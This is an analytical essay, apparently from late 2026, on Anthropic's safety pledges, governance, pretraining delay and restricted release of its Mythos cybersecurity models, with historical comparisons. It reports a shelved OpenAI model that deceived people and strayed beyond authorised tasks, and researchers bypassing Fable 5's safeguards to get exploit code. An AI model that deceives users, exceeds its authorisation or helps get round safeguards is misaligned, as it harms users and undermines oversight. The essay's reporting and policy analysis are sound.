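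Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. The company can also benefit from looking careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If so, some of Anthropic's caution attracts enough talent to be worth the expense. That is a good reason to expect this kind of caution to last, but it doesn't apply to precautions that recruits never hear about.

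Companies have also delayed models close to release. In February 2025, Amodei delayed the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for further tests because Anthropic's safety staff worried that it might help someone make biological weapons. He did this even though competitors were about to release models and he was closing a large funding round. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, says that after almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared.

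OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal wrote that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Customers don't want a model like that either, so OpenAI also had some commercial reason to shelve it, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Even so, OpenAI gave up a finished model in a close race, which is good evidence that its tests can stop a launch.

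### The six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since estimated how much time this gains (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's forecasting model to study a separate measure, a wait before a company uses each new AI model for research into more capable AI. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

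| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

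The six weeks shrink to days mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods, so the later training run will probably start from a better design. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The waits have a larger effect because they apply to each new model, though researchers can still use the previous one in the meantime.

These estimates measure only how long dangerous AI is postponed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days. But the estimates are far below the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

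Outsiders also can't check the dates. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would be busy with later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule. However, the October filing had already disclosed to investors a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in the filing could have legal consequences. The writer therefore believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

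Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. So the delay was probably real, but it has so far done Anthropic little harm. Extending it in January while OpenAI was pulling ahead would be stronger evidence of care. Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if safety work falls short.

### Who could overrule the executives

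Both companies have bodies meant to keep them to their purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public mission. The law of Delaware, where it is incorporated, lets them give up profit for safety but rarely forces them to. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital that loses access to a model can't sue on this ground unless it is also a large investor.

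The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and Exame reports that they can elect a majority of the board even now that the company is listed. Their appointments include the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Blocking a profitable release against Amodei's wishes would be a much harder test for directors like these, and there is no well-known case of that. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

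*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's Trust and board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. It also alleges that Anthropic put secret clauses in severance agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company, and dropped them only after a public outcry over similar clauses at OpenAI. Such clauses would silence the people most likely to expose misconduct by executives.

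OpenAI began as a nonprofit, whose board had full legal control of the business that grew out of it. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom expected to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, threatened to leave. Within five days, Altman had returned and most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board.

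A law firm's review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. We can therefore learn little from the episode about which side was more careful. But it is very good evidence that a board with every legal power it needs can still lose if investors and staff can take the company's value elsewhere. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they turned against a popular chief executive whose staff had just become millionaires.

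Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned about a quarter of the company and can appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the restructuring only on conditions, including that directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide about safety. Public officials therefore have a role in holding OpenAI to its word, which they don't have with Anthropic's Trust. But when the new structure began, almost the same people sat on both boards, so to overrule the company's board, the foundation's directors would mostly have had to reverse their own decisions. OpenAI's safety staff gave the explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so it doesn't show that the foundation would act if its directors and the executives disagreed.

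### Should a well-meaning company set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University who studies politics and technology, thinks all this attention to Amodei's character misses the point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he argues that commercial ambition distorts good intentions in predictable ways, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. He says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any that got in its way. He wrote this in September, seven months after the company had done so with its promise to stop.

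Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by the company has no such backing. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if the company matches those salaries, he expects them to depend on it. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

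According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, AI companies have let evaluators in but without the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Invited evaluators can still be useful. METR published its findings about Anthropic's acceleration even though they made the company's public report look too reassuring.

A defender of Anthropic can reply that in September 2026 no public body was ready to set the pace of AI development instead. The main American agency for testing AI had a budget of about $10 million, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter saying that the world lacked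 the tools to pace AI progress deliberately. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei himself compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

The reply is only partly right. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site quotes the group as saying that the US government could require companies to pace AI development today, with almost no preparation. On that view, officials lack the will more than the means. Karpf adds that the Federal Trade Commission could be much tougher on AI companies under existing law. Companies also influence how ready the government is. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would have given the government narrow powers to stop a model.

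The lack of a regulator gives Anthropic good reason to restrain itself in the meantime, but it doesn't entitle the company to write the permanent rules. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution". He and Karpf both want binding rules, but Karpf doesn't think the companies should shape them.

### More careful than rivals, or careful enough

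The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine AI developers on safety in July 2026. Anthropic came first and had the best marks in five of six areas, but its overall grade was only a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. No company got an A in any area, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for gradually abandoning their bans on military work.

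Tegmark chairs the institute that ranked Anthropic the safest of nine companies, and he signed the statement against Anthropic four months later, so goodwill towards the company can't explain the ranking. His positions are consistent, because the safest of nine companies can still be unsafe. Much of the quarrel about Anthropic comes from one side defending its safety relative to other companies while the other attacks its absolute level of safety.

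Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the delay, supposes for illustration that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. On those numbers, Anthropic would be right not to stop alone, because stopping would double the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%. But by continuing, it would impose a 20% risk of disaster on everyone else, which no regulator would accept from an aircraft maker or a power station.

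A company that aims only to be more careful than its rivals can relax whenever they do. Anthropic's revised policy includes some plans that the company expects to carry out whatever others do, but its strictest standards now apply only if competitors meet them too. If the whole industry became careless, Anthropic could remain the most careful company and still follow its policy while the danger grew.

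The index also measures little of what critics of gatekeeping fear, because none of its six areas (risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing) is mainly about who gets access to a model. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral, which came last, said it was also a risk to have a few companies deciding "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral sells open models and had just failed the assessment, so it had a strong motive to point to other risks, but the index does largely omit this one.

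How much care is enough depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably take an international agreement. If Lifland is right, no company can be careful enough by itself, however good its intentions. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would find this out, and Anthropic has not named a result that would make it stop regardless of what its rivals were doing.

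## What happened when Anthropic restricted its Mythos models

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that a danger was serious enough to keep a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, off the market, though it hasn't named a danger that would make it stop building AI. Its handling of Mythos Preview and the models that followed is the most fully documented case so far of a company deciding who may use a technology it considers dangerous.

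### Who got Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to the model. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic named these eleven in its announcement, but said only that it had admitted about 40 other organisations. It promised participants up to $100 million of free use and pledged $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

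All eleven are American, and four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have made or announced large investments in Anthropic. Almost any sensible list would have included these companies, despite the appearance of favouritism, because a flaw in Windows or in Amazon's cloud exposes a vast number of people at once. The scarcity of power, water and healthcare organisations in the first group is harder to defend, and in June Anthropic was still only planning a systematic way for cybersecurity organisations to apply.

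About three weeks after the launch, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security, and some also believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The National Security Agency was already using the model, so the government may also have wanted to protect its own access to a limited supply.

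The programme grew on June 2, after several weeks of talks with the government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, selected on the criterion that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This was a reasonable way to ration a few places, but it meant that a regional hospital would be among the last to get access. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing, with about 200 members, had reached at most one in a thousand of them.

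### What defenders found and what they fixed

By May 22, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

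Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Its figures for serious flaws show how much work remained after the model had finished:

| Stage reached by May 22 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Real, though some less severe than estimated | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
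| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went out without human checks, at the maintainers' request. The patch count was low partly because little time had passed and because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing them. But several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch.

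The totals later grew much larger. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the figures come from a survey of only some partners, who classified their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true number is higher.

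However, the company has not published what share of their flaws the partners have fixed, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). That share matters because an attacker may need only one flaw. If a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. If the defenders fix half of the flaws, the chance is still 92%, but if they fix 90, it falls to 40%. The partners may have done better than this suggests, because the flaws that Mythos found most easily are probably the ones an attacker with a similar model would find first. Even so, 129,000 discoveries could mean a large gain in security or a small one.

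### What Fable 5 opened and what stayed closed

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. The company had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch, so the earlier statement may just have been cautious. But Goldman (2026) points out in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had filed confidentially for its share sale just over a week before the release, which gave it a commercial reason to hurry.

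Outside tests are better evidence than the timing. Testers in a bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. But Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

The public could now use the model for nearly everything except cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a separate AI system detected a request in one of these areas, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. It cost $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text), down from $25 for Mythos Preview.

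The biology restriction was especially broad, covering most questions in the field. Anthropic justified it with a test in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's shell. Its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised biological models without being trained for the task. Gene therapists use such viruses to deliver treatments, but the ability to predict these effects could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

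Anthropic limited Fable 5 so that it gave AI developers worse answers, without notifying them, on work such as designing chips or building the systems that train large models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the passage describing these limits from the model's 319-page safety document. Anthropic could rewrite the user's request or alter the model's internal processing. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It later apologised and made the limits visible, but kept them.

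### The June export controls

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign users, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut out all users because it could not reliably check their nationality immediately. According to DW, the administration was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could misuse powerful models.

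The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

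If those tests were fair, foreign spies could get almost everything the order denied them elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. But it says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, a claim it would have been foolish to invent while negotiating with the government.

On June 26, officials let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). They lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked routine programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

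The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing partners could presumably go back to it in the meantime. But American defenders got the newer model back first, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over foreign partners when the controls ended. Glasswing had admitted organisations abroad because an attack on their software could be catastrophic, and they were in as much danger after June 12 as before.

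### How the White House came to choose customers

The government had already been planning to help choose customers. President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers would show such a model to the government up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners.

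Ten days later, the export controls showed that officials could stop a release without a licensing law. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who was taking part. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

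The center, a progressive think tank, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic. It imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but because the list is unpublished, the public would have no easy way to find out.

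In July, the government launched Gold Eagle, which White House (2026) material describes as a clearinghouse for reporting and patching software flaws. CNBC's sources said it would also decide which organisations got new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises CNBC's report as saying that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true, since a company could be legally free to refuse but afraid to.

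Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials kept the finished framework private. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly how much of the decision was still up to the developers.

### Wider access by December

Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners when it released Fable 5.1 to the public in September. In October, it merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access:

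| Level | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations protecting their own systems, small security firms, some individual researchers | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, finding and confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Security testing firms and teams inside organisations | Also simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Specialized Access | A limited group of organisations testing high-risk systems such as power grids | The fewest restrictions |

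Anthropic expects many companies to qualify for the first level and aims to answer them within days. It reviews applicants jointly with the government only for Specialized Access. Glasswing members moved to that level without needing new approval for the models they already used. According to this public description, the government has a say mainly over the most sensitive uses, a narrower role than CNBC's sources described in July.

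The company tested the access levels by giving Opus 5.5 ten simulated hacking operations, with five attempts at each. Its safeguards stopped all 50 attempts by a user outside the programme. Four attempts succeeded with Defense Access, and 34 with Red Team Access, so defenders got little of the model's ability to attack. Access levels like these are a much more precise restriction than giving some organisations the whole model and everyone else nothing.

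By November, vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic priced at $8 per million input tokens, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview. By December 1, it was available on Amazon's cloud service for the US government. The contractor Booz Allen said that one analyst using the original Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. Organisations without access to such a model still needed a larger team and months to do the same work.

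### Danger, competition and scarce chips

Danger explains some of Anthropic's restrictions much better than others.

| Restriction | Explanation from danger | Explanation from competition |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding Mythos Preview | Strong, because the model could find flaws faster than people could fix them | Weak, because Anthropic gave up sales and helped rivals such as Google secure their software |
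| Blocking cybersecurity and biology in Fable 5 | Strong, though the blocks also caught harmless work | Weak, because the blocks annoyed paying customers |
| Blocking distillation | Moderate, because a copy might have no safeguards | Strong, because a copy would compete with Claude |
| Limiting help with frontier AI development | Moderate, because faster AI research could be dangerous | Strong, because rivals lost help that Anthropic kept |

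The last restriction did Anthropic the most harm. Anthropic explained in its safety document that recent models could speed up their own development, and that the limit would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". But those terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, whether or not those models are dangerous, so a university team building a very cautious rival would break them. Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic's own researchers could use the same model to advance the frontier.

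Anthropic hid only the limit on AI development. Hiding it might have made it harder to evade, since people don't try to get around a block they don't know about, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic used visible blocks for hacking and biological weapons, where evasion could do more immediate harm.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. He was right about the damage to trust, because a rule affecting 0.03% of traffic gave people a reason to doubt all the other restrictions, including those with good safety reasons. Critics could also exaggerate the rule's effects. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" when asked for the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. The written policy was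 aimed at people building frontier models, though a filter could catch medical researchers by mistake.

Anthropic was also short of chips. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then add it back when it had enough capacity. The same shortage could have made a small programme convenient in April. But a company that is only short of chips can raise its prices or make customers wait, without checking whether those customers protect critical software. Scarcity is therefore at most part of the explanation for Glasswing.

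### The Stimson Center's case for resilience

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions on access give a few companies and government agencies too much control and distract from better protection. The center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, wants governments to spend more on patching software and strengthening infrastructure. It points out that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget while tightening control over models.

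The essay cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. It therefore predicts an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year, and argues that restrictions can only delay the danger. It acknowledges that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, but warns that less well-meaning companies will use it as a precedent.

Anthropic's own figures strongly support the point about patching. By May, finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. The company promised 25 times as much in credits for its model as in donations to open-source security groups, although partners could also use the model to write patches.

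The claim that restriction distracts from resilience is weaker. Glasswing was an attempt to repair software, and a delay is useful only if defenders use it to make repairs. The essay doesn't show that the proposed budget cut had anything to do with restricting models. A government could delay the spread of a dangerous model and pay more people to patch software at the same time.

Organisations without access were also less exposed than the list of 200 with access suggests, because many of them use products made by those on the list. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a village clinic gets the fix without applying to Anthropic. This doesn't help if the clinic's weak point is an old scanner that its maker no longer updates or a booking system written by a local firm. If the clinic installs updates slowly, it may be temporarily worse off, because attackers can use a published patch to work out the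 flaw, and AI like Mythos helps them do it faster.

The Stimson Center's criticism therefore applies best to organisations with unusual or neglected software and few technical staff. The June executive order directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Defense Access later gave some of them a way to apply for access. But a clinic with nobody to check a model's findings would get limited value from that access.

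### How long Anthropic controlled access

For about three weeks, Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos, until the White House objected to its plans. Its technical advantage may not have lasted much longer. On May 5, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's abilities. Anthropic's update later that month cited two exploit-writing tests on which Mythos was still ahead, so the models may have been equal at only some tasks. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, which would make it roughly as capable as they were when Glasswing began.

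These events are good evidence that a company cannot easily keep control over access to a powerful model. Within three months, and without a new law from Congress, officials had delayed an expansion, shut off two models and begun to influence the list of customers. Anthropic complied the same day. The state was clearly much stronger than the company, at least in June 2026.

The evidence is weaker for the scenario Ajeya Cotra fears most, in which a company keeps its best AI for itself. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, offered it to government agencies and sold it to large companies, so officials knew there was a model to control. The framework in the June order lets the government see a model before its release to trusted partners, but a company that planned no release could avoid that step. Within Anthropic, the export controls applied only to foreign staff. METR later discovered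 that the company had three unreleased models, which shows that a developer can be well ahead of what its customers see even after the government has intervened.

The government's intervention gave more power to the executive branch rather than spreading it widely. The executive branch was fighting Anthropic in court over military use of its models. According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, one court permanently blocked a government designation of the company as a security risk, while an appeals court upheld another. The June shutdown ended through negotiation, after Anthropic made several promises to the officials who had imposed it. A company in that position has a strong incentive to accept the government's choice of customers.

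### The comparison nobody can make

Nobody released Mythos Preview to the public without safeguards, so there is no way to know how many attacks the restriction prevented. There has been no catastrophe, perhaps because Glasswing stopped criminals from using the model to break into thousands of hospitals, which would make it an enormous success. But the benefit was much smaller if most criminals would have kept stealing passwords anyway, which is often easier than finding a new flaw.

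The loss to defenders is just as uncertain. An unrestricted release might have helped hundreds of thousands of them find flaws months earlier, but attackers would have started searching on the same day. Patching had fallen so far behind by May that attackers would probably have gained more at first. A delay of a few months therefore looks sensible, but this doesn't show that Anthropic chose the right 50 organisations or needed to leave most of their names out of its announcement.

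GPT-5.5 is the closest thing to a test of what would have happened if Mythos had been generally available, because it was on general sale by June and Axios considered it as capable as Mythos. But GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, and OpenAI limited its specialised cybersecurity model to selected users. Fable 5 also had safeguards, so its release doesn't show what Mythos would have done without them.

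Researchers could still learn more about how much organisations benefit from being on the list. They could compare break-ins at the first 50 Glasswing members with break-ins at the 70 or so organisations that Anthropic wanted to add in April, when the White House objected. Comparing members with all other organisations would be misleading, because Anthropic chose organisations that attackers particularly want to reach and that often have excellent security teams. To make the fairer comparison possible, Anthropic would have to give researchers both lists and the dates on which each organisation got access and fixed its flaws.

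## What earlier private control of technologies did

Outsiders don't have the lists that would show what organisations lost by not having access to Mythos, but economists have made this kind of comparison for older technologies. The best studies cover genetics and electronics, where a company controlled something other people wanted to build on and then lost that control at a known time. The evidence about companies that gained power over states is rougher, because there is usually nothing similar to compare them with.

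### Celera's hold on 1,682 genes

In 1990, the publicly funded Human Genome Project set out to read the complete sequence of human DNA and publish it. Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, started a competing effort in 1998. The project's laboratories posted new data within a day, while Venter planned to release Celera's data every three months. When the project objected, he replied that a company did "not have to release the data at all", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

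Celera and the public project both published drafts of the human genome in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and by 2003 the public project had covered every gene in Celera's draft. In between, 1,682 genes, about 6% of those now known, were available only from Celera. Its terms were fairly generous. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to sell a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the database, although they knew the data would all be public within two years.

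The economist Heidi Williams compared these genes with others that the public project sequenced in 2001. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, reports how much research and product development had followed by 2009:

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
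| Genes with a firm link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps exaggerate Celera's effect, because the public project sequenced genes of known medical value first and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it became public. The number of papers on each group rose in the year its genes became public. The later group never caught up in the share of genes linked to a trait, and Williams could not rule out that an extra year of Celera's control caused the permanent loss of a year of research. From all her tests, she estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

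These mild terms did so much damage partly because a firm that wanted a licence had to tell Celera its idea, and Celera was developing products of its own and could have copied it. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. People who build on a closed AI model have similar worries, and the developer can also change the model or withdraw it.

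The estimate doesn't show how much science lost overall, because some researchers may have switched to other genes. Celera also hurried its rival, which moved its target from 2005 to 2003 soon after Celera entered. Celera held 1,047 genes for about a year and 635 for about two, or roughly 2,300 gene-years in total. That averages about one month for each of the 27,882 known genes. If Celera's entry brought the average gene forward by more than a month, research probably gained from it, even if each year of control delayed work on a gene by a full year. A faster race was a benefit here because gene sequences are not dangerous in the way a frontier model might be.

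### Why gene patents had no such effect

Williams later studied gene patents and got a different result. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) used both successful and unsuccessful patent applications. Patented genes already looked more valuable before they were patented. After allowing for this, the paper found that patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment.

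The difference may come from who could see the information. A patent application describes the invention publicly, and the owner has to go to court to stop someone from using it. Celera controlled the data itself, so researchers had to accept its contract before they could see the data. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but Williams cites other work that fits it. Surveys of biomedical researchers suggest that restricted access to data, materials and software changes which projects they choose. When the chemical company DuPont lost control over certain genetically engineered mice, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20 to 40%.

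A closed AI model is much more like Celera's database than like a patented gene. The genetic evidence therefore supports the complaint that researchers can't access frontier models, but gives little support to a general objection to companies owning their inventions.

### Bell's patents and Bell's customers

Patents can still do harm when one dominant company holds thousands of them. In the 1950s, AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network and made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. The US government sued in 1949 to separate the equipment maker, Western Electric, from the rest of the system. The case ended in January 1956 with a decree that left Bell intact but confined it to telecommunications and made it license its existing patents for free to almost anyone.

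*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that the decree, which freed 7,820 patents, led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. A working paper with the same title (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared how often later inventors cited Bell's patents and other companies' patents of the same age, in the same technical field and with the same number of earlier citations. Citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% over five years. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies, which had probably found it easier to get licences before.

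Telecommunications, the industry the government had wanted to open up, did not benefit. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Competitors could use Bell's inventions for free, but they had almost no one to sell to. Rules that forced a leading AI developer to share its models could fail in the same way if the developer also controlled the cloud services or office software through which customers used AI.

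The government also depended on the company it was trying to restrain through the lawsuit. Bell Labs had helped develop radar in the Second World War and ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. With the Defense Department's support, Bell got the case frozen in 1952 because of the Korean War. The defense secretary later told the attorney general that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The government settled without requiring the split, and AT&T did not give up its local telephone companies until 1984.

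This is a mild version of the dependence that Cotra fears. Bell used that dependence to protect a monopoly and never tried to govern, and regulators limited its profits throughout. But it needed only lobbying and a good research laboratory to keep its monopoly for decades.

### The East India Company

The East India Company received a monopoly on English trade with Asia in its royal charter of 1600, and it hired soldiers to protect its trading posts. In 1757 they defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. In 1765 the weakened Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, and the revenue paid for more soldiers. By 1803 the Company had around 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British army.

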